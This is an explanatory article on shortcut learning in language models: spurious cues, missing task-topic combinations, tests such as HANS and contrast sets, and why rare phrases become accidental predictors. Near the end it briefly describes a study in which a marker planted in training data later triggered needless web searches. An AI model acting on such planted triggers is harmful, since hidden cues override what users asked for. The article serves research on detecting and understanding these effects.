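# Spurious shortcut features in language models: how rare phrases and missing task-topic combinations teach the wrong cues

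## What is a shortcut, and what do gaps in the training data have to do with it?

In machine learning, a shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on the data a model learned from but fails on other data, because it relies on something that only happened to accompany those answers. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes image-recognition networks that seemed to recognise cows but relied on the grass around them, and so failed on a cow at the beach. Language models can make the same mistake with a phrase, a sentence pattern or the subject of a request. Often the cause is a gap in the training data, where no examples show what to do when the phrase or subject appears without what usually accompanies it.

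### How language models learn

A language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Pretraining repeats this step over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web.

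A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which usually combines several methods. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same next-token training as pretraining, on example prompts paired with the desired responses. In preference training, people or another model compare two responses to one prompt, and training makes the preferred response more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone.

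None of these methods gives the model the rule its developers have in mind. The model receives examples or scores, and many different rules can fit them. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) identifies a weakness in post-training data, which shows that a behaviour should occur but rarely shows the full limits of when it should. For example, a thousand polite refusals teach the model how to refuse but much less about which requests to refuse.

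### Cues, spurious correlations and shortcuts

A cue is any property of an input that a model uses to decide how to respond. It can be a single word, the order of the parts of speech, the general subject of the text, or an n-gram, which is a sequence of n consecutive words or tokens ("translate this contract" is a 3-gram of words). Models need cues, but a cue becomes a problem when it is correlated with the right response in the training data but not in general. This is usually called a spurious correlation. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) describes the intuition similarly, as a feature that is useful in the training data but unreliable elsewhere.

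Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions. Their paper predates today's chat models and draws mostly on image recognition, but the definition is still used. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann and colleagues, 2024) makes it more precise in a taxonomy that starts from a task and identifies the input features relevant to solving it as intended. Any correlation between the answer and some other input feature is spurious, and a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on that correlation. A shortcut is therefore a property of the model rather than the data, and a dataset can contain many spurious correlations that a given model never uses.

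The definition also makes relevance depend on the purpose. Suppose a model has to sort bird photographs into landbirds and waterbirds. If the sorting should go by the bird's body, the background is a spurious feature, even though waterbirds do spend more time near water. If someone wants to sort the photographs by habitat, the model should use the background. Steinmann and colleagues call the link between waterbirds and water "world-induced", since it exists outside the dataset. Other spurious correlations are "sampling-induced", meaning they arise from how someone collected the data, as when only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature.

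Some cues that can mislead a model are still needed to understand the text. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish irrelevant features from those that are relevant but not enough to determine the answer. A date stamp on a film review is irrelevant because changing it doesn't change the reviewer's opinion. The word "not" is relevant because removing it often reverses the meaning of a sentence, but it is insufficient because its presence alone doesn't make a review negative.

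### Two tasks, two topics and two empty cells

A gap in the training data creates the opportunity for a shortcut. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 1,000 requests, half to translate a recipe and half to summarise a contract. The task is what the prompt asks for (translating or summarising), and the topic is what the prompt is about (cooking or law).

| | Recipes | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
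| Translate | 500 | 0 |
| Summarise | 0 | 500 |

The zeros mark missing combinations, which are pairings of a task and a topic that the training data do not contain. The data include both tasks and both topics, but only two of the four possible pairings.

Two simple rules fit these data. The verb rule is to translate when the prompt contains "translate" and summarise when it contains "summarise". The topic rule is to translate recipes and summarise contracts. Each rule picks the right task for all 1,000 requests. For the request "translate this contract", however, the verb rule gives a translation and the topic rule gives a summary. This request is a counterexample to the topic rule, meaning an example on which the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers. The training set contains no counterexamples, so it provides no evidence against the topic rule.

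More data of the same kind would not help. With 500,000 translated recipes and 500,000 summarised contracts, both rules would still fit every example. Geirhos and colleagues point out more generally that shortcut opportunities do not disappear when a dataset simply grows by some orders of magnitude. The correlation in the example is perfect, but it is still spurious. According to Steinmann and colleagues, a correlation's strength does not affect whether it is spurious.

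Suppose the developer notices the gap and adds five requests to each empty cell: five contracts to translate and five recipes to summarise. The training set now holds 1,010 requests, and the verb rule gets all of them right. The topic rule gets the ten new ones wrong, which refutes it as a complete account of the data, but it is still right about 99% of the time. In the larger dataset of a million requests, the same ten additions would lower the topic rule's accuracy by only about a thousandth of a percentage point.

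A model could also score 1,010 out of 1,010 in training by following the topic rule in general and memorising the ten exceptions one by one. Large networks have the capacity to do this, and Steinmann and colleagues note that they may memorise the examples that lack the shortcut instead of learning the relevant features. A perfect training score therefore does not prove that the model follows the verb, even when the data include counterexamples.

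Researchers build the same grid on purpose from real text. For one experiment in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), researchers trained a model only on positive restaurant reviews that mentioned the ambiance and negative ones that did not. In these 4,038 examples, a mention of ambiance perfectly predicted the verdict, and the model learned to predict a positive verdict when a review mentioned ambiance. The researchers set aside 4,279 reviews from the other two cells as a test.

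Research on compositional generalisation studies how models handle combinations missing from their training data. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) gives the example of a model that has seen yellow apples and green bananas and should therefore recognise a green apple. *AnyGoal* (2026), which concerns networks that predict how a physical environment will change, makes the general point that accuracy on the training data does not determine what a predictor will do on new combinations, because predictors that agree on the training combinations may differ on others.

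How much a gap matters depends on which cells are empty. In *Compositional Risk Minimization*, Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) study the bird photographs with only one of the four cells, waterbirds on land, empty. They write each combination as a row of ones and zeros. Under their assumptions about how the attributes combine, they prove that a classifier they designed can extend to a new combination when that combination's row is a weighted sum of rows already seen, with weights that add up to one.

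The same test applies to the recipes and contracts. If the four positions stand for translate, summarise, recipe and contract, a translated recipe is (1, 0, 1, 0), a summarised contract is (0, 1, 0, 1), and a translated contract would be (1, 0, 0, 1). Every allowed mixture of the two rows in the training data has equal numbers in the "translate" and "recipe" positions, so none can produce a translated contract, which needs a one and a zero there. If the developer also supplies summarised recipes, (0, 1, 1, 0), then translated recipe minus summarised recipe plus summarised contract gives (1, 0, 0, 1). One additional pairing therefore makes the fourth recoverable in principle. The theorem doesn't guarantee this for an ordinary language model, but it explains why the original grid, with its two filled cells on a diagonal, is so uninformative.

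### Why an ordinary test set does not reveal the difference

Developers normally test a model on examples it did not see in training. They usually shuffle the available data and hold some of it back, so the training and test sets come from the same source. This catches a model that has merely memorised its training examples, but not one that has learned a shortcut, because the test set contains the same spurious correlation. If the source contains only translated recipes and summarised contracts, so does the test set, and both rules score 100% again.

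Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this by training a small network on pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could tell them apart in at least three ways: by shape, by counting white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by location. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its performance fell to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes to other positions. This showed that it had relied on location. The researchers expected it to use shape, but it could not have learned this from the training pictures, because all three rules fit them.

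A few counterexamples in the source may not be enough to expose the shortcut in testing. A test set of 200 requests from the source that produced the 1,010 would hold two counterexamples on average, and about one such set in seven would hold none. A model that follows the topic would typically score 99%, and a developer could easily attribute the two errors to chance. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes a measure that avoids this problem by computing the error separately for each group of examples and reporting the worst. The topic rule has an error of 100% by that measure, because it fails on every translated contract. A test with equal numbers of examples in all four cells would also expose the rule, which would score 50%. Both methods require someone to think of dividing the data by task and topic first.

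### A wrong cue, a memorised example or a missing ability

A model's bad answer can come from a shortcut, a lack of ability, or memorisation. Suppose it fails on "translate this lease", a request that it has never seen. If it returns a competent summary, it has probably taken a shortcut by using the topic as its cue for the task. If it attempts a translation and gets the legal terms wrong, it may lack the ability to translate legal prose. If it translates the five contracts from its training set flawlessly but fails on every other contract, that suggests it has memorised those five. The distinction matters because counterexamples can weaken a shortcut, but a model that cannot translate legal prose needs to learn how.

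Murray and colleagues' arithmetic example is a clear case of a wrong cue. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Anthropic's model Haiku 4.5 answered no, and then gave 5+8=13 as the correct sum. The model could evidently do the addition, but something in the form of the question led it to contradict the user.

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, distinguish memorising a prompt from memorising a pair of names. A model that has memorised the prompt "Where is Paris located?" succeeds only with that exact wording. A model that has memorised the pair Paris and France tends to answer "France" under almost any wording, even one that makes no sense. High scores can hide this second kind of memorisation because the answer is so often right.

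Shortcuts and memorisation are harder to tell apart when a model does well than when it fails. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, examined this problem in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Models keep a good part of their accuracy on MNLI, a widely used test set for this task, even after every noun is deleted. They may have seen the test items during pretraining and still recognise them without the nouns. The remaining words may also contain cues, since the people who wrote MNLI's sentences often used words such as "not" to make a contradiction.

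To decide between these explanations, the two researchers built 368 new items from Wikipedia text that appeared after 1 September 2026, too late for any of the eight language models they tested to have seen it. Of these, 168 imitated MNLI's style and 148 avoided its best-known cues. When nouns were removed, the models kept 50–75% of their above-chance performance on the MNLI-style items and 37–57% on those that avoided the cues. Memorisation cannot explain this advantage, because the items were new. When the researchers instead kept only nouns and verbs, which removed words like "not", the advantage reversed in all seven models tested this way. Most items were labelled by a single volunteer, and the two styles differ in sentence length as well as in cues, so the direction of the effect is more certain than the exact figures.

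In the same experiment, the models scored 93–98% on intact items without familiar cues. They could therefore draw the inference without such cues, even though they could also exploit cues when the rest of the sentence was missing. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that a benchmark cannot distinguish inference from cue-following if both earn the same score. A model with a high score on such a benchmark may be using a shortcut, even if it is fully able to draw the inference.

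## How can a test show which cue a model uses?

A test can show which cue a model uses if the shortcut and the intended rule lead to different results. Researchers can hide the part of the input that the intended rule needs, build examples on which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer, or make a small edit that changes the right answer and check whether the model's answer changes too. The studies that established these designs, from 2018 to 2020, tested models much weaker than today's, so their scores are outdated, but researchers still use the designs.

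### Hiding part of the input

Much of this work uses natural language inference, in which a model labels a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, as entailment (the hypothesis follows from the premise), contradiction or neutral (neither). Because the label depends on how the two sentences relate, a model that receives only the hypothesis should do little better than one that always picks the most common label.

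Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only single words and pairs of adjacent words. It correctly labelled 67.0% of the test items in SNLI, a dataset built on photo captions, where always choosing the most common label would score 34.3%. On the two test sets of MNLI, which covers more genres, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label.

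The cues came from the way crowd workers wrote the data. They received a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label, and many used the same quick methods. To contradict a caption about almost any activity, they wrote that the person was sleeping. For entailment, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "guitar" with "instrument", and for neutral hypotheses they often added a cause or a purpose. The instructions may have encouraged these methods, since their sample hypotheses for a picture of two running dogs included "There are animals outdoors". Length was also a cue, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 tokens were neutral.

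Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, applied the same test to ten datasets, and their hypothesis-only model beat the most common label on six. To find tell-tale words, they estimated the probability of a label *l* given a word *w*:

p(*l* | *w*) = count(*w*, *l*) / count(*w*)

Poliak and colleagues counted words in SNLI hypotheses and found that "nobody" appeared 52 times, always in a contradiction. "Sleeping" appeared 108 times, 88% of them in contradictions. In another dataset, the cue seemed to be bad grammar. The dataset's makers had produced many of the non-entailed hypotheses by swapping in an unsuitable word, which turned "That is the way the system works" into "That is the road the system works". Poliak and colleagues checked 50 hypotheses that the model had correctly labelled as not entailed and 50 that it had correctly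 labelled as entailed. Only 20% of the first group were grammatical, compared with 88% of the second.

A high score on partial input shows that the visible part carries information about the answer, but that information need not be spurious. In one of the ten datasets, the hypothesis-only model correctly judged "Experts were sentient" to be true and "The campaign was sentient" to be false, which it could do from general knowledge of what the words mean. Similarly, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested current models on BioASQ, a set of biomedical yes/no questions with evidence passages, and found that the models kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance without the passages. A simple classifier trained on the questions did no better than always giving the most common answer, so the wording held no obvious cues, and the models most likely knew the biology.

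Hypothesis-only tests also measure cues in the data, not whether a model that receives both sentences uses them. To study such models, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test items into "easy" ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and "hard" ones, which it had not. They then tested three leading models trained on complete pairs. The best scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The cues evidently helped, but they cannot explain the whole score, because the model's result on the hard items was still well above the 33% or so expected from guessing. Hard items may still contain cues. If a researcher removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains in entailed and neutral hypotheses and becomes a cue for those labels.

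### Building examples on which the shortcut fails

When a dataset has a suitable structure, researchers can cancel a whole set of related cues at once. Niven and Kao (2019) did this in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, using a task about unstated assumptions in arguments. Each item contains a claim, a reason and two possible assumptions, called warrants, and the model has to pick the warrant that makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

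BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, scored 77% on this task in its best run, three points below the average for people without training. Niven and Kao suspected that BERT was using the word "not" as a cue. In 64% of the items, "not" appeared in only one of the two warrants, and that warrant was correct 61% of the time. A rule that picked the warrant with "not" and guessed on the remaining items would be right only about 57% of the time. In the test portion, the warrant with "not" was correct only 52% of the time. When BERT received only the two warrants, its best run still reached 71%, so the warrants must have contained other cues. The researchers found several, including common words such as "is" and "are" and pairs such as "will not".

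Niven and Kao then added a mirrored copy of every test item, with the claim negated and the answer reversed. When the claim becomes that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, for example, the other warrant becomes the right one. Every warrant is now correct in one item and wrong in its mirrored copy, so any rule that uses only the warrants must score 50%. BERT, trained on the original data, scored 53% in its best run and 50% on average. Niven and Kao concluded that it had learned nothing about argument comprehension. Their evidence supports this for a model fine-tuned on the task's 1,210 training examples, but it does not rule out that BERT could have learned the task from better data.

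Other cues depend on both the premise and the hypothesis, so a hypothesis-only test cannot detect them. In MNLI, for example, a hypothesis made entirely of words from the premise is usually entailed. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) around three shortcuts of this kind. For each shortcut, the table gives an item on which it wrongly predicts entailment, and the numbers of MNLI training examples that support it and that contradict it.

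| Shortcut | What it assumes the premise entails | Premise → hypothesis | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | Any complete grammatical unit within it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

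Each shortcut is a special case of the one above it, so the examples counted for it are also counted for the one above. MNLI has only 261 counterexamples among its 392,702 training examples, and 133 of them have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could fit these 133 by keeping the overlap rule and adding an exception for negation.

HANS has 30,000 items, made from 30 sentence templates. Half agree with the shortcuts and half contradict them. McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT. All four were almost always right when the shortcut gave the right answer. When it gave the wrong one, they scored below 10% in most cases, although guessing would give 50%. The gap between the halves is more informative than a low average, because a model that just couldn't process the sentences well would make mistakes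 in both. Crowd workers averaged only 76% on HANS, but they did about equally well on both halves.

The result still does not show which rule the model uses. A general tendency to answer "entailment" on such sentences would produce the same scores, so McCoy and colleagues describe the behaviour as consistent with the three shortcuts. HANS can also detect only the shortcuts its makers thought of.

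### Making small edits that change the answer

Researchers can make a small edit to an existing test item that changes the right answer but almost nothing else. This lets them test a model without knowing which shortcut to look for. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) calls a group of such variants a contrast set. Formally, a contrast set for a test input *x* with the right answer *y* is a sample of inputs *x′* within a small distance of *x*, usually chosen so that their right answers *y′* differ from *y*. In practice, no formula measures the distance, and experts on the dataset decide which edits are small but meaningful. They do not consult a model while editing, because that would tailor the test to one model's weaknesses.

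The main measure is consistency, the share of sets in which the model gets every item right, including the original. Suppose a set consists of "translate this contract" and "summarise this contract". A model that follows the topic and summarises all contracts gets one of the two right, so its accuracy is 50%, but its consistency is zero.

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each. On IMDb film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 84.2% after experts rewrote reviews to reverse their verdicts, and its consistency was 77.8%. On DROP, which requires reasoning about numbers and events in a passage, the model's score fell from 79.9 to 54.2, with a consistency of 39.0%. For most datasets, each edited item took one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours for about 1,000 items.

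Inconsistent answers show that a model ignored a difference that matters, but usually not which cue it used instead. A narrow set of edits can help identify that cue. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks", while in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". A program for analysing sentence structure got both versions right in only 17.3% of such pairs. Since each sentence had two reasonable choices, this low figure means that the program rarely changed its choice when the end of the phrase changed. Gardner and colleagues infer that it had a fixed preference for one of the two words before "with".

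Passing a contrast set proves much less than failing one. The edits cover only a few of the possible inputs near each item, so a model can answer every edited item correctly and still use a rule that fails on other inputs. The same limit applies to HANS and any other finite test.

### Why a failed item may not reveal a shortcut

A model that fails on HANS may be unable to use word order, or its training data may not have been enough for it to learn that word order matters for inference. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to tell these explanations apart. They trained a model further on a few examples from the challenge set, then tested it on both the original and the challenge data. If the model does well on both, the original training data probably lacked variety. If neither score changes, the model probably has a weakness that a few examples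 cannot fix. If the original score falls, that suggests the two datasets require conflicting rules.

All three outcomes occurred. One challenge set added "and true is true" to the end of MNLI hypotheses, and another added "and false is not true". These additions do not affect the right answer, but they lowered the scores of two models trained on MNLI. For one of the models, further training on 100 challenge examples closed more than 90% of the gap on both sets without much harm to its original score. On a challenge set with misspelled words, further training barely helped either model.

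A set of number problems produced the third outcome. After training on 100 examples, one model had closed the whole gap but did substantially worse on the original data. It is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from so few examples. In this challenge set, 35% of the hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those were neutral. Three simple rules of this kind were enough to score above 80%. A model can therefore improve its score on a challenge set by learning a new shortcut. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports the same trade-off in a model that draws inferences from tables. After 100 to 300 challenge examples were added to its training, the model scored higher on the harder items but lower on the original ones.

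The evidence suggests that models fail on HANS mainly because of their training data. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new examples made from HANS's 30 templates to MNLI's training set, and the retrained models generally did very well. To check whether the models had just memorised the templates, the researchers repeated the experiment with some templates left out. BERT handled some of the missing patterns, such as sentences that begin with an adverb. But when its added data contained only passive sentences that do not entail the hypothesis, it scored 0% on passives that do. It had probably learned another shortcut, which was to treat every passive premise as non-entailment.

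Some challenge items are also strange enough to cause errors for other reasons, which researchers can check by giving the items to people. Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on four of their datasets, with different team members writing and answering the items. Their scores were only 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited items than on the originals. The results for HANS were less reassuring. Linguists scored 97%, but crowd workers scored 76%, well below the 92% that other researchers had measured for crowd workers on MNLI.

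Strange inputs can also bias a model towards one answer regardless of content. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted all nouns from MNLI items, the recent model DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of them, up from 52% on intact items. Its raw accuracy retained only 22% of its above-chance performance. This rose to 49% when the researchers corrected for the bias by subtracting each label's average score over all items before picking the highest. HANS sentences are far less damaged than sentences without nouns, but all of HANS's counterexamples have the same right answer, "non-entailment", so a similar bias would distort their scores in the same way.

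Chance in training also affects which cue a model uses. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs used the same pretrained model and data, and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting values of the final layer, which assigns the labels. On ordinary MNLI items, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On HANS items that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", the models' scores ranged from 0% to 66%, with an average of 19%.

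The variation differed between kinds of items. On passive sentences that contradict the overlap shortcut, the best of the 100 models scored only 4%, so that failure did not depend on an unlucky run. But for the subject-object swap, testing a single trained model reveals little about what BERT generally learns from MNLI. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can settle on many solutions that fit the data about equally well, and that small chance differences determine which one it reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on the same 100 models. Those that used word order and those that relied on overlap occupied separate regions of possible network settings, each with low training error.

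### Later benchmarks and recent models

Later test makers tried to remove known cues from the start. For *Adversarial NLI* (ANLI, 2019), people wrote hypotheses over three rounds to try to fool strong models. A model trained on only the hypotheses scored 42.6% on the second round and 41.5% on the third, above the one in three expected from guessing, so some cues remained. But the same model trained on complete pairs reached only 43.3% and 43.0%, so the test had become so difficult that it could hardly show whether a model used the premise.

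Other benchmarks covered more kinds of shortcut. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) combined the three from HANS with others, including a style shortcut made by rewriting MNLI premises in the language of the Bible. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) made subtler cues and varied their strength. In one experiment, they added the word "honestly" to restaurant and business reviews with a probability that depended on the rating: 0% for one star, then 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% for five stars. They multiplied these probabilities by a number λ between 0 and 1, so that at λ = 0.6 only 60% of five-star reviews contained the word. After fine-tuning the models, they tested them on one set with the same pattern and another with the pattern reversed, where "honestly" appeared mostly in low-rated reviews.

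Some cues did not depend on any particular word. For one, reviews opened with an added sentence that gave the place where they were written, more often a country for high ratings and a city for low ones. The test sets used countries and cities that did not occur in the added training sentences, so a model could exploit the pattern only by recognising whether a place was a country or a city. For another cue, a language model rewrote texts in the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway. In beer reviews, the cue was the opinion of the aroma, which correlated with the palate rating that the model had to predict.

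BERT was vulnerable to every type of shortcut. When "honestly" accompanied the stronger emotions in a set of short online comments, BERT's accuracy fell from 91% on the matching test set to 20% on the reversed one. Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned three of Meta's open Llama models from 2023 and 2024 and scored them on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives each label equal weight. Their scores generally dropped less than BERT's, but the larger model did not always have the smaller drop. With "honestly" in the reviews, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 fell from 0.72 to 0.16, while the 7-billion version fell only from 0.51 to 0.47. With the Shakespeare and Hemingway styles, all three models lost more than half their score on the emotion data. Weaker correlations generally caused smaller drops.

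More recent tests move a familiar sentence pattern to a new topic, train models on two features that always occur together, or alter well-known puzzles so that the usual answer is wrong. Researchers have also begun to test actions, not only labels. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), a marker planted in factual training questions later triggered needless web searches on mathematics problems, though markers related to code had little such effect.

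The most current scores for inference come from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, who in November 2026 tested eight large language models without fine-tuning them on the task. They measured how much of a model's above-chance performance survives when they damage the input:

*R* = 100 × (*s*_damaged − *c*) / (*s*_clean − *c*)

Here *s* is the model's score and *c* is the score expected from guessing. With three labels, a drop in score from 90% to 70% gives an *R* of about 65. With all nouns deleted, the seven models that answered directly kept 36–70% on MNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI, which has fewer cues in its hypotheses. Size made little difference. The 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of the open model OLMo 3 kept 68% and 70% on MNLI.

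To see whether cues in the hypothesis explained this, the researchers repeated the easy/hard division from 2018. On MNLI, three open models, including both versions of OLMo 3, lost less on the easy items than on the hard ones. The four models queried through a cloud service generally showed no such difference. But on the newly written items in MNLI's style, all eight models lost 11 to 28 points less on the easy items, and the difference was statistically reliable for seven. This links the models' resilience to the kind of cues that Gururangan and colleagues described.

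The eighth model, xAI's Grok 4.7, reasons before it answers, and it did not follow the pattern on the older benchmarks. Without nouns, it kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, so it gained much less from the benchmark with more cues. This result comes from one model tested on 400 items per task, without the correction for answer bias, so it is unclear whether reasoning made the difference.

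## Why can a phrase seen only a few times become a strong cue?

A phrase that occurs in only a few training examples can easily appear with the same response every time by chance. The other examples do not contain the phrase, so they provide no evidence against the link. This matters for language models because they learn a lot from short sequences of words.

### How much word sequences explain

The simplest kind of language model, an n-gram model, only counts. To predict the word after "once upon a", a 4-gram model looks up how often each word followed those three in its training data:

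P("time" | "once upon a") = count("once upon a time") / count("once upon a")

Researchers test how closely neural language models' predictions agree with those based on such counts. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined 1,418 saved copies of models from different points in pretraining. The models had between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The researchers recorded the log-probability that each copy gave to words in more than 110,000 web sentences outside its training data. They tried to predict these log-probabilities from each word's overall frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words.

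At the peak, the three quantities explained 86–98% of the variation, depending on the model. This was early in training, when the models' predictions mostly followed how common each word was. The fit then declined, most of all for the largest models, but after the first few steps it never fell below 50%. Over the course of training, the predictions came to resemble longer n-grams, from single words up to sequences of five. The fit had already declined by the time the larger models did well on standard benchmarks, and Michaelov and colleagues think the models' predictions probably reflected more complex cues as well as simple statistics by then.

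Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, used a larger set of counting rules. Each rule uses up to seven preceding tokens and can keep a token, drop it or treat it as a wildcard. In one children's story, "Roxy loved to" came before "climb". The best-fitting rule matched a full stop, any one token and then "loved to" in the training data, and predicted "play". The neural model made the same wrong prediction.

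The best rule's top prediction for the next token matched the model's in 79% of cases on simple children's stories and 68% on Wikipedia. However, Nguyen chose the best of 378 rules separately for each prediction, after seeing the model's output. A single fixed procedure, which used the longest recent sequence that also occurred in the training data, matched the model on the stories only 56.7% of the time. Nguyen calls the rules descriptions rather than explanations because the method provides no way to predict which rule will fit.

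Even a close fit would not show that a network stores counts or looks up sequences. A model that had learned grammar and an n-gram model would both predict a noun after "the old", because n-gram counts reflect grammar too. To establish a mechanism, researchers have to find the parts of the network that produce the prediction. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) does this for two-token sequences by identifying parameters that are necessary and sufficient for predicting the next token from the current one alone. Michaelov and colleagues cite earlier work that found neurons in Meta's OPT models that seem to respond to only a few specific n-grams.

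N-gram counts are also a weak predictor of whether a model's answer is right. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) counted how often phrases from general-knowledge questions appeared in a training corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens. These counts separated right from wrong answers with a score of about 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

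Nguyen examined a model's predictions after seven-token sequences that occurred only once in its training data. The predictions closely matched what had followed some of these sequences in training, but had almost nothing in common with what had followed others. A match does not prove that the single occurrence caused the prediction, since shorter and more common sequences may have favoured the same token. But the mismatches show that one occurrence is often not enough to make a sequence a strong cue.

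### How chance produces perfect predictors

Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, and a phrase with no connection to the verdict occurs in *k* of them. The first of these reviews can have either label. Each of the others has a one in two chance of matching it, so the probability that all *k* have the same label is

(1/2)^(*k*−1) = 2^(1−*k*)

The table applies this to 100,000 such phrases.

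| Occurrences of each phrase | Probability that all have the same label | Expected number among 100,000 phrases |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 2 | 50,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 16 | 6,250 |
| 10 | 1 in 512 | 195 |
| 20 | 1 in 524,288 | 0.2 |

With five occurrences each, about 6,250 phrases predict the training labels perfectly by accident, but they do no better than chance on new reviews. With three balanced labels, the probability that a phrase seen *k* times is a perfect predictor by accident becomes 3^(1−*k*), which still leaves about 1,235 such phrases.

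The calculation assumes that the occurrences are independent. In real data, five reviews with the same unusual phrase may come from one author or one template, which makes them more likely to share a label. The table therefore probably understates how many rare phrases appear with only one label.

More data from the same source would remove most of these accidental links, because a phrase that occurs 50 times instead of five will almost certainly appear with both labels. But a larger dataset also adds new rare phrases, and some of those will also predict the label perfectly.

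### Why an audit can miss rare phrases

An audit of a dataset looks for words that occur with one label more often than chance would explain. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a test for this, based on a strong assumption: in a language-understanding task, no single word should reveal the label by itself. Even "amazing" can appear in a negative review, after "not" or in a sarcastic remark. Under this assumption, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. The test computes

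z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

where *n* is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with a given label, and p₀ is the share to expect if there is no link. With two balanced labels, p₀ is 0.5. A large z means that chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

For a phrase that occurs five times, always with the same label, z is 0.5 / √(0.25/5), or about 2.2. For a word that occurs 5,000 times, 55% of them with one label, z is 0.05 / √(0.25/5,000), or about 7.1. The word scores much higher, even though the phrase predicts the label perfectly in the training data and the word is barely better than guessing. This is because z is meant to measure how strong the evidence for a link is, and five occurrences provide little evidence. But a model in training doesn't run this test before it uses a phrase.

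An audit also has to correct for the number of words it tests. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words in SNLI using a Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted error rate, here 1%, by the number of tests. This raises the threshold to a z of about 5. With two balanced labels, a phrase that always accompanies the same label has a z of √*n*, so it needs 25 occurrences to reach that threshold and cannot reach it with five. The word "nobody", which occurs 52 times in SNLI's contradictions, has a z of about 10.

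Lowering the threshold to 2.2 would catch the five-occurrence phrases, but it would also flag all 6,250 that agree by chance. The formula also relies on an approximation that holds only for large *n*. It assigns a z of 2.2 a probability of about 1.3%, but the exact probability that all five occurrences have a given label is 1 in 32, or about 3%.

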